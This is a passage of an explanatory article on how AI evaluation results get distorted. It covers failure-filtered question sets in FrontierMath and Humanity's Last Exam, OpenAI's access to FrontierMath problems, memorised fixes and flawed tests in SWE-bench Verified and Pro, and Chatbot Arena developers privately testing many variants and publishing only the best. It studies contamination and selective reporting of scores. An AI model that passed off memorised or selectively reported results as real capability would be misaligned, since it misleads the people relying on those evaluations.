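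First Proof also concluded that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much further behind than general AI benchmarks suggest. Even with only ten problems, there is strong evidence that Humanize is weaker than the leaders, since it failed all nine that ProofCouncil solved. But Humanize was the only open-weight entrant, and its harness may partly explain its result. For example, MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did with a single prompt. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

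First Proof publishes its old problems with their solutions, so each round needs new ones. Private sets such as FrontierMath can be reused but are harder for outsiders to inspect. Other developers can still try First Proof's old problems, but their results aren't directly comparable. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes an offline run of a harness called Ansatz on the October problems after their release. A second language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers but didn't review the proofs, so Ansatz could get credit for a correct conclusion with a faulty argument. First Proof's referees would have marked down such an answer.

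## FrontierMath and sets filtered by what models fail

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, announced in November 2024, also relies on unpublished solutions, but Epoch keeps most of the problems secret so it can reuse them to test each new model. Every answer is a number or other mathematical object that a computer can check, so FrontierMath doesn't need referees.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes several hundred problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem had to be new, and a guess had to have less than a 1% chance of being right. Expert reviewers checked the problems for mistakes and ambiguities. When Epoch had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 problems had errors. By July 2025 the set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which start at undergraduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4.

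Requiring a checkable answer excludes most proofs, and a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Asok (2025) reports in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* that models tested on draft Tier 4 problems sometimes found the answer by solving a much simpler, related problem.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not list failure by a current model as a condition for including a problem in FrontierMath. None of the six models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems, probably because the problems were hard, with little or no effect from filtering out those that models could solve.

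For Tier 4, by contrast, Epoch offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Thirty of them met in Berkeley in May 2025 to finish the set. Epoch asked participants to produce versions of their problems "resistant to current AI problem-solving strategies", and Asok says they spent most of the first day watching models attempt their drafts. The written criteria that Asok lists still didn't require a model to fail, but the payments gave mathematicians an incentive to write problems that o4-mini would fail.

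### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but most people didn't know this when the benchmark was announced in November 2024. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the announcement but got permission only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December, and even then Epoch didn't say what OpenAI had access to. In January 2025, Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. Many contributors hadn't known about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

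By then OpenAI had announced that o3 solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when other models solved about 2%. OpenAI's access therefore raised the possibility of contamination and benchmark overfitting. In a reply on the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the problems. OpenAI also denied having used them to guide o3's development.

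Mathematicians disagreed about how serious this was. In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard said he felt tricked. He had told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on the set, it was "game over for mathematicians". Jason Rute, an AI researcher, thought people were being too hard on Epoch, since they had for years trusted AI companies not to train on public benchmarks. He also said that about a quarter of the problems were at olympiad or undergraduate level. A model could therefore score 25% without cheating or solving anything close to research mathematics.

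Epoch responded with a holdout of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't get. It was still finalising that set in January, so the holdout couldn't have checked the o3 score when OpenAI announced it. Later tests did use it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
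| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If OpenAI's access had helped the model, it should have scored higher on the problems in the first column. It did in Tiers 1 to 3 but scored lower in Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the holdout is small. The ten-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

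### Two scores for o3

Epoch published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports. The model scored about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and manage its work), it may have allowed more computation per problem, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A fourth explanation came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a pre-release o3 and said the public version was a different model.

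The change of problems can't easily explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means the model solved 45. If the later set kept those 180 problems, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would score 45 / 290, or about 16%. The rest of the gap would have to come from differences in the model, scaffold or computation, or from luck.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Most of the attention went to the 25%. Both figures could be correct for the settings used, but a customer who bought access to o3 in April probably got performance closer to the 10%.

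The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that how OpenAI elicited the model's capabilities may partly explain the gap.

### Scores after the corrections of 2026

In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On 12 June Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Those 147 problems are 42% of the original 350, far more than the early estimate of 1 in 20.

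Models quickly reached high scores on the corrected set. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. OpenAI later announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. If OpenAI tested Astra on the 41 private problems that remain in that tier, Astra missed one.

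Some of the rise since GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on Tier 4 comes from the repairs, because a model can't get credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. Comparing scores across the two versions therefore overstates how much the models improved.

A pre-release version of Astra solved 3% of Bloom's open Erdős problems. That test required Lean proofs and Bloom had picked hard problems, which explains part of the gap between this score and the 98% on FrontierMath. Another cause is that every FrontierMath problem had an author who already knew how to solve it.

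### What happens when a model's failures choose the questions

Suppose a curator tries model A once on each of 1,000 candidate questions. A always solves 300 of them, never solves 500, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 200, so on average it solves 400, or 40%. The curator discards the solved questions and keeps the roughly 600 that A missed, including about 100 of the even-chance questions.

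A's score on the new set is zero by construction. If someone runs A again, it will solve about half of those 100 questions:

50 / 600 ≈ 8%.

The apparent improvement is regression to the mean, running in the opposite direction from the rerun of a model's published successes. Other models of the same overall ability can get very different scores:

| Model | All 1,000 candidates | The 600 that A missed |
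|---|---|---|
| A, on the run used for filtering | 40% | 0% |
| A, run again | 40% | 8% |
| B, with the same strengths as A | 40% | 8% |
| C, with strengths unrelated to A's | 40% | 40% |

A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that C was five times as good as A. If C came out a year after A, the difference would look like a year of progress.

Real models do vary in this way from run to run. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in the web app and 6 of 48 on Epoch's own scaffold, but only 4 were the same. If Epoch had built a test from the 42 problems that the model missed the first time, the second run would have scored 2 out of 42, or about 5%, with the same model. (The two runs used different software, which may account for some of the variation.)

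*Humanity's Last Exam* also selected questions that models failed, but used several models instead of one. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. *Humanity's Last Exam* attributes the models' nonzero scores on the finished exam to noise in their answers. Its organisers chose to leave in the questions that models later got right, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Filtering again would have further lowered the scores of the models used as filters without making the exam any better at measuring them.

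The penalty also applies to models related to the filter. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered question sets with several language models and compared the rankings before and after. On two of the sets, stronger models still usually beat weaker ones, but the exact order depended on the filter. Models ranked lower when the filter was built from the same pretrained model. Some of the changes in ranking may have been noise, because filtering also moved scores towards chance, where small differences decide the order.

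Many newer benchmarks drop a question if enough models on a panel answer it correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) shows that a panel model's own vote can only hurt that model, because a correct answer can help to remove a question but never to keep it.

The size of the penalty depends on the filtering rule. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, uses a mild rule that accepts a question if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Suppose each of the five models answers half of all candidate questions correctly, independently of the others. The rule then keeps 26 of every 32 candidates, and each of the five scores about 42% on them, while an equally good model that wasn't used in the filter scores 50%. If the rule had required all five to fail, they would score zero and the other model would still score 50%.

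On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, OpenAI's access to solutions could have helped its models. But paying for problems that o4-mini failed to solve could have hurt them, because later OpenAI models may share some of o4-mini's weaknesses. Astra still scored 98%, which suggests that a filter based on one model's failures makes a test hard only for a while.

### Wrong answer keys pass the filter

A model also "fails" a question when it gives the right answer and the answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. It misses 190 sound questions and appears to miss all 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% of the candidates to

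50 / (190 + 50) ≈ 21%

of the finished test. No model could then score above about 79% except by reproducing the curator's mistakes. The better the filtering model, the worse this gets, because it removes more of the sound questions.

This may have happened to *Humanity's Last Exam*, despite its expert review. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Without the error rate among the questions that models answered correctly, it isn't possible to tell how many of the 16 are there because of the filter.

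FrontierMath allows a rough comparison because only Tier 4's payments rewarded problems that models failed. Figures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* imply that Epoch corrected or removed 38% of the problems in Tier 4 and 43% of those in Tiers 1 to 3, which doesn't suggest extra errors in Tier 4. But Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems, compared with 2% of the others. The Tier 4 problems were also more advanced, so the higher removal rate may be unrelated to the payments.

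### FrontierMath: Open Problems

In early 2026 Epoch launched a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 unsolved problems, and it had 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians propose problems from their own research, and an editorial board judges how significant a solution would be. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* explains that Epoch doesn't select problems for being difficult for AI. Any list of open problems is still partly filtered by failure, because it leaves out everything that people or existing models have already solved.

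A program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23. No known method could produce one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate. For problems that need a construction for every whole number, a model submits an algorithm, and the verifier tests it on large numbers for which nobody has a construction.

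This limits the benchmark to problems that ask for an object or an algorithm. Epoch AI says its ideal would be "a random sample of all unsolved math problems", and acknowledges that the benchmark is biased towards concrete constructions, especially in combinatorics and number theory. Epoch adds in its FAQ that AI may be especially well suited to such problems. If so, success rates on this list would overstate how well AI does in mathematics as a whole.

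Some of the problems may be impossible, which would also push the solve rate down. A verifier can't detect this, because it can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists. Epoch roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems are impossible. If AI systems solved 10 of the 50, they would have solved 20% of the list but between 22% and 33% of the problems that have a solution.

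Bloom and Adamczewski's paper on the Erdős benchmark criticises this format because most open problems ask for a general proof and some verifiers supply only strong numerical evidence. Epoch had already removed two problems because their verifiers might not recognise a correct solution. Epoch also had a sensible reason for avoiding Lean. A model may find a solution but struggle to write it formally, and Epoch wanted to measure the mathematics separately.

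Epoch sells access to the verifiers to help pay for more problems, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. Buyers must tell Epoch and the problem's contributor about any success. Epoch's published terms include no requirement to report failures, so a developer could make thousands of private attempts and the public would hear only about the ones that worked. Epoch also runs models four times on each problem itself, but on 27 June 2026 it stopped showing their failed attempts on its website.

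### Why removing solved problems makes rates hard to compare

Epoch retires each problem once a person or an AI has solved it, because later models could look up the solution. It therefore doesn't publish percentage scores for this benchmark, and says it won't produce a score for comparing models.

Each removal leaves a harder set for the next model, as on Bloom's list of open Erdős problems. If two models can solve the same 5 of 50 problems, the first one tested scores 5 out of 50 and the second scores 0 out of 45. Adding new problems could change the second model's score again, depending on how hard they are.

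In March 2026 Epoch AI also removed a problem from the list after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. An AI had already produced a solution, which people then developed further. The decision may have been right, but if reviewers find a problem less interesting once a machine has solved it, such removals will lower the count of AI successes. Epoch tries to guard against this by having mathematicians rate each problem's significance in advance.

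The count of AI solutions also depends on how Epoch labels them. Epoch at first credited AI only with solutions that AI had found autonomously. When people and AI together found the M23 polynomial in August, Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label, applied it to several problems, and suggested treating them as AI solutions in analyses that need a yes-or-no answer. For an analyst who followed that advice, the relabeling alone would have raised the number of AI solutions.

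Bloom and Adamczewski keep solved problems in the Erdős benchmark and record who solved them. Models without internet access whose training data ends before the first solution can still attempt all 68 problems on equal terms.

Keeping the problems also lets researchers measure how reliably a model solves them. Across the benchmark run and some extra attempts, a few with larger budgets, the pre-release Astra solved Problem 74 in 6 of 6 tries, Problem 126 in 4 of 4, and Problem 548 in 1 of 3. If Epoch had retired each problem after its first solution, each would count as one success, and the results wouldn't show that the model solved the first two almost routinely but may have needed some luck on the third.

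## SWE-bench Verified and test sets made from fixed software bugs

Programmers solve problems in software projects every day, and they often write automatic tests to go with a fix. A benchmark can reuse the problems and the tests, so nobody has to invent questions or pay experts to grade answers. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, in 2023.

SWE-bench takes its problems from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. For each problem, Jimenez and colleagues rewound the code to just before the pull request. A model gets the old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests, and has to edit the code to resolve the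 issue. A program then runs the project's tests. At least one test fails on the old code and passes with the human fix, and any such test must also pass with the model's fix. Other tests check that the model hasn't broken anything that used to work.

On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes about 33 lines. The best-performing model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

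### From 90,000 pull requests to 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294, or 2.5%. Each requirement they used to select pull requests excludes a different kind of programming work.

| Requirement | Work it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Maintainers merged the pull request | Rejected and abandoned fixes |
| It resolves a reported issue | Cleanup and new features that nobody filed an issue for |
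| It changes the project's tests | Most documentation, and fixes that came without tests |
| At least one test goes from failing to passing | Changes that leave the program's behaviour alone, such as reorganising code |
| The code installs and runs | Work on software that is hard to set up |
| The tests don't call functions or classes that the fix created | Many new features |

Bugs that nobody has fixed are also missing, just as unsolved lemmas are missing from First Proof. The remaining tasks are concentrated in a few projects. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks, and the top three projects together supply 64%, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

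Some of these tasks were unfair. In one, the hidden test required the exact wording of a warning message, which programmers had settled on in a pull request discussion that the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers checking each. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks from the rest.

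GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. If the 500 are typical of the tasks that passed review, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the discarded ones:

(16 − 0.317 × 33.2) / 0.683 ≈ 8%.

The discarded tasks were therefore much harder to pass but not all impossible, and OpenAI itself called the filtering probably "overzealous".

The review also removed most of the long tasks. Developers estimated that about 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI tried to keep as many of these as possible, but only 45 made it into Verified. About 12% of the long tasks survived, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. A likely reason is that tests for bigger changes more often check for something the issue never mentioned. A Verified score is therefore weak evidence of performance on tasks that take more than an hour.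 Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing "simple bugs in a small set of well-known repositories".

Easier tasks may not fully explain the doubling of GPT-4o's score. When OpenAI averaged the results of several agents at each level of difficulty, scores also rose within levels, most clearly for the shorter tasks. This is what one would expect if the review removed unfair tasks.

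### What models remember of public fixes

Every accepted fix in SWE-bench is public, along with its tests and discussion. AI companies train models on public code, and a model can learn a fix without training on the pull request, because all later versions of the project contain it. Release notes may also describe the fix.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 251 patches (proposed code changes) written by a GPT-4 agent. The analysis found that the issue text contained the complete solution in about a third of cases. Having the solution in the issue makes the task easier, although real users do sometimes suggest a fix when they report a bug.

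Jimenez and colleagues checked early on for contamination by comparing models' results on issues fixed before and after the start of 2023. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older issues and 4.23% of the newer ones, and the researchers found the small difference reassuring. But the models had been given the files that needed changing, so the comparison couldn't detect whether they had memorized where a bug was.

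Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested exactly that. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, without any code or list of files, and asked which file needed fixing. Some issues mention the file, so they also scored the models on only those issues that contained no file paths or import statements. OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified:

| Source of the issues | o3, all issues | o3, issues with no file path or import |
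|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the drop from the first row to the second to memorization of specific tasks in Verified, but the human review could also have caused it. Reviewers removed issues with vague descriptions, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess.

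The drop from the second row to the third is better evidence of memorization, because both sets come from the same projects and OpenAI did not select the tasks in either for clarity. All ten models did worse on the newer issues, by 9 to 19 percentage points. But they all faced the same issues, so the drop could also have occurred because the newer bugs were harder to locate.

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues tested whether models had memorised the fixes themselves. They deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the accepted fix, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues from the same projects. Any two correct fixes will share some code, so the 34.9% is weak evidence alone, but the drop to about half on newer issues is hard to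 explain without some memorisation.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) found a larger gap with a stricter test. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file in the fix for 65% of Verified tasks, but for only 12% of 500 bugs from five other popular Python projects. Some of this gap probably arises because fixes in the other projects tend to involve more files, since the gap narrowed when the model had to name just one correct file, which it did for 73% of Verified tasks and 43% of the other bugs.

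Finding the right file is only part of fixing a bug, so none of these experiments shows how much memory raises the final score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring this by disguising the projects. They kept the bugs and tests the same but reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Django's "QuerySet", for instance, might become "LedgerSuite".

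Disguising the tasks lowered the scores of four models by 6 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

The drop on Verified might instead have occurred because unfamiliar names make any project harder to work on. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model scored 17.27% with or without the disguise. This is weak support for their view that memory explains the drop, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. If it had lost the same share of its successes as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and random variation could hide a difference that small.

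A model's memory of a project can also be a fair advantage. Memory of Django, for example, helps programmers who use the model to work on Django. Programmers with private code get no such help, so a Verified score will probably overstate how useful the model is to them.

### The audit of February 2026

Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

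They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the human fix that a correct solution didn't need. One task from the project pylint failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the issue. Both the original rule against tests that call newly created functions and the human review should have removed this task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't requested in the issue. For example, one pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, had resolved three issues, but the model was shown only one of them. The other 5.1% had other problems.

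OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended that other developers stop too.

The 59.4% is easy to misread as the share of the whole benchmark that is flawed. It is about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, and

82 / 500 = 16.4%.

Because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, overly strict tests should be far more common among the 138 than among the other 362, just as selecting questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. The number of flawed tasks among the 362 is unknown, so 16.4% is the minimum share of flawed tasks in the whole set. If a tenth of the 362 were flawed, the total would be about 118 tasks, or 24%.

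The minimum may be close to the true figure for tests that are too strict, because o3 reliably passed the other 362 tasks. It could hardly have done so if their tests rejected correct solutions, unless it had memorized the fixes. The audit was much less suited to finding tests that are too weak. These tests accept wrong solutions, so o3 would tend to pass such tasks and OpenAI would leave them out of the audit.

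### Which fixes the models could reproduce

OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified, over 15 turns per task. GPT-5 knew the fix and the tests and could adjust its approach as it went. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

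- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the issue and the accepted fix, including the line numbers.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the four lines of code that a fix had removed and quoted the comment above them word for word.
- GPT-5.2, given the ID and part of the issue, wrote the two lines that the accepted fix had added to Django's login code.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, but the model put the two-line change a few lines too early. It still reproduced from memory a condition about missing passwords that the issue's title doesn't mention.

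These examples are evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions. They don't show how common this is, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks yielded examples like these for each model. In a similar exercise by Chen and colleagues, people revealed each issue to a model piece by piece. Each model tested recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

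### Errors that push the score in opposite directions

Overly strict tests lower a model's score, and memorised fixes raise it. These effects can partly cancel out, which makes the score look more accurate than it is.

Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks reject every solution except one with some unstated detail, and the other 418 are sound. Two models can each fix 90% of the sound tasks. The first remembers nothing and scores

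0.9 × 418 / 500 ≈ 75.2%.

The second remembers enough to pass 31 of the flawed tasks as well, so it scores

(0.9 × 418 + 31) / 500 ≈ 81.4%.

The second model scores 6.2 points higher, although the two are equally good at fixing bugs. This gap is slightly larger than the six-point rise in the best score over the six months before the audit. A developer that removed SWE-bench from its training data would be at a disadvantage, and the gap could be larger if memorization also helped on the sound tasks.

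Weak tests also raise scores by accepting incorrect patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests for Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, so weak tests don't help all agents equally. An earlier study of three systems, described in *What's in a Benchmark?*, found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. The 19.78% figure may overstate the share of wrong patches from current agents, since the stricter tests could also reject some correct ones.

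Some organisations still run Verified, but with a warning. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* and uses the 484 tasks that work on its own computers.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro too, but much less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

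Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, when comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, treat this gap as evidence against benchmark scores in general, but they caution that Pro's tasks were deliberately longer and harder. Within eight months of Pro's release, the best score on its public tasks had reached 80.3%.

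In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 of them to be broken. The Decoder gives a simple example in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two.

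Because the filter covered every task, OpenAI could calculate percentages out of all 731 tasks, which gives 27.4% for the first review and 34.1% for the second. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, these figures describe the whole public set. They could still be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth.

The filter also covered the tests and models' attempts, and this audit found weak tests. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The best score, 80.3%, suggests that they matter. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, and to reach 80.3% it would also have to pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would make some of those passes easy, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the strict tests required.

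### Sets refreshed with new bugs

Another remedy, which Jimenez and colleagues suggested in 2023, is to keep adding issues newer than a model's training data. SWE-rebench does this by automatically collecting recent issues from GitHub. The 110 issues that Chen and colleagues used came from its March 2026 batch.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on that batch of new issues, a gap of 29.5 points. Contamination should not be blamed for the whole gap, because disguising the projects in Verified lowered the score by only 11.2 points. The model may still have remembered some of the disguised problems, but the new issues may also be harder or less fairly tested. Human review doubled GPT-4o's score when OpenAI created Verified, so even a model that remembers nothing could score much lower on a batch without an equally strict review.

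Using new issues also does not remove the original selection effect, because a benchmark that draws them from merged fixes with tests still omits the bugs that nobody fixed and most of the work in the table of requirements above.

Batches can also differ greatly from one another. Prathifkumar and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet each issue along with a list of the project's files. It named every file in the fix for 44% of 109 issues from SWE-rebench's January 2025 batch and for 22% of 50 issues from the September batch. Both batches are newer than the November 2024 training cutoff they give for the model, so contamination is unlikely to explain the drop. The September issues were probably harder to locate or involved more files. As with the changing list of open Erdős problems, a fair comparison of two models requires testing both on the same batch, with issues newer than either model's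 training data.

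## Chatbot Arena and reporting only the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of chatbots based on visitors' votes, with no fixed problems or answer key. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the answer she prefers. The site then reveals the models' names. Researchers linked to UC Berkeley launched it in May 2023, and it had collected about 3 million votes by spring 2025. It later became LMArena, and the company that runs it is now called Arena.

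A company can influence which of its models' Chatbot Arena scores the public sees, but AI companies don't choose the questions and there are no solutions to leak. Chatbot Arena therefore shows a publication effect with few other distortions.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that Arena's *FAQ* likens to the Elo ratings used in chess. If two models have ratings *a* and *b*, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

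1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. The site picks the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the ranking, in April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete there. They had data on about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

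The data the operators released left out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked each unnamed model who it was. Judging by the replies, 27 of the private models came from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. These counts are approximate, since a few of Meta's 27 are based on only one or two replies. Meta was about to release Llama 4, so it may have been testing more than usual.

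The practice was probably older. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google retook it the next day with a different model. Singh and colleagues thought Google was unlikely to have produced two first-place models within a week without testing several variants at once.

A company that tests variants privately learns the rating of each one. It can then release the variant it likes best, and the public never sees the other ratings. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one provider that tested 27 private variants before one of its models appeared publicly in second place.

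Another problem was that Meta's public entry wasn't the version of Llama 4 that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also added the downloadable version to the ranking.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private ratings, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing from 27 variants. Instead, they estimated the effect of private testing in two ways.

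In one simulation of model variants with an average true rating of 1200, testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. In a related simulation, a weaker model family overtook a stronger one because its developer could test several variants while the rival developer submitted only one.

The second was a live test. In March 2025 the researchers submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

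The 17-point gap between the identical copies is a normal result of chance. Their ratings had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the different variants is harder to explain by chance alone, so one of them was probably better at winning votes.

### How much luck adds to the best rating

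Suppose a company tests *N* equally good variants. Each measured rating is the true rating plus an independent error drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The company publishes only the highest rating.

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one error is below *x*. The chance that all *N* errors are below *x* is then *F*(*x*) multiplied by itself *N* times, or *F*(*x*)^*N*. A single variant has a 16% chance of a rating more than *s* too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one is that lucky is

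1 − 0.84²⁷ ≈ 99%.

Singh and colleagues prove that the largest error is above zero on average whenever a company tests at least two variants and the ratings contain any error. The average is the area between two curves:

∫ (*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)^*N*) d*x*.

For a bell curve this comes to about 1.54*s* for 10 variants and 2.0*s* for 27.

For evenly matched models, *s* is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives 6.3 points for 3,000 votes and 11 points for 1,000.

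| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best rating | With 3,000 votes each | With 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 14 points | 25 points |

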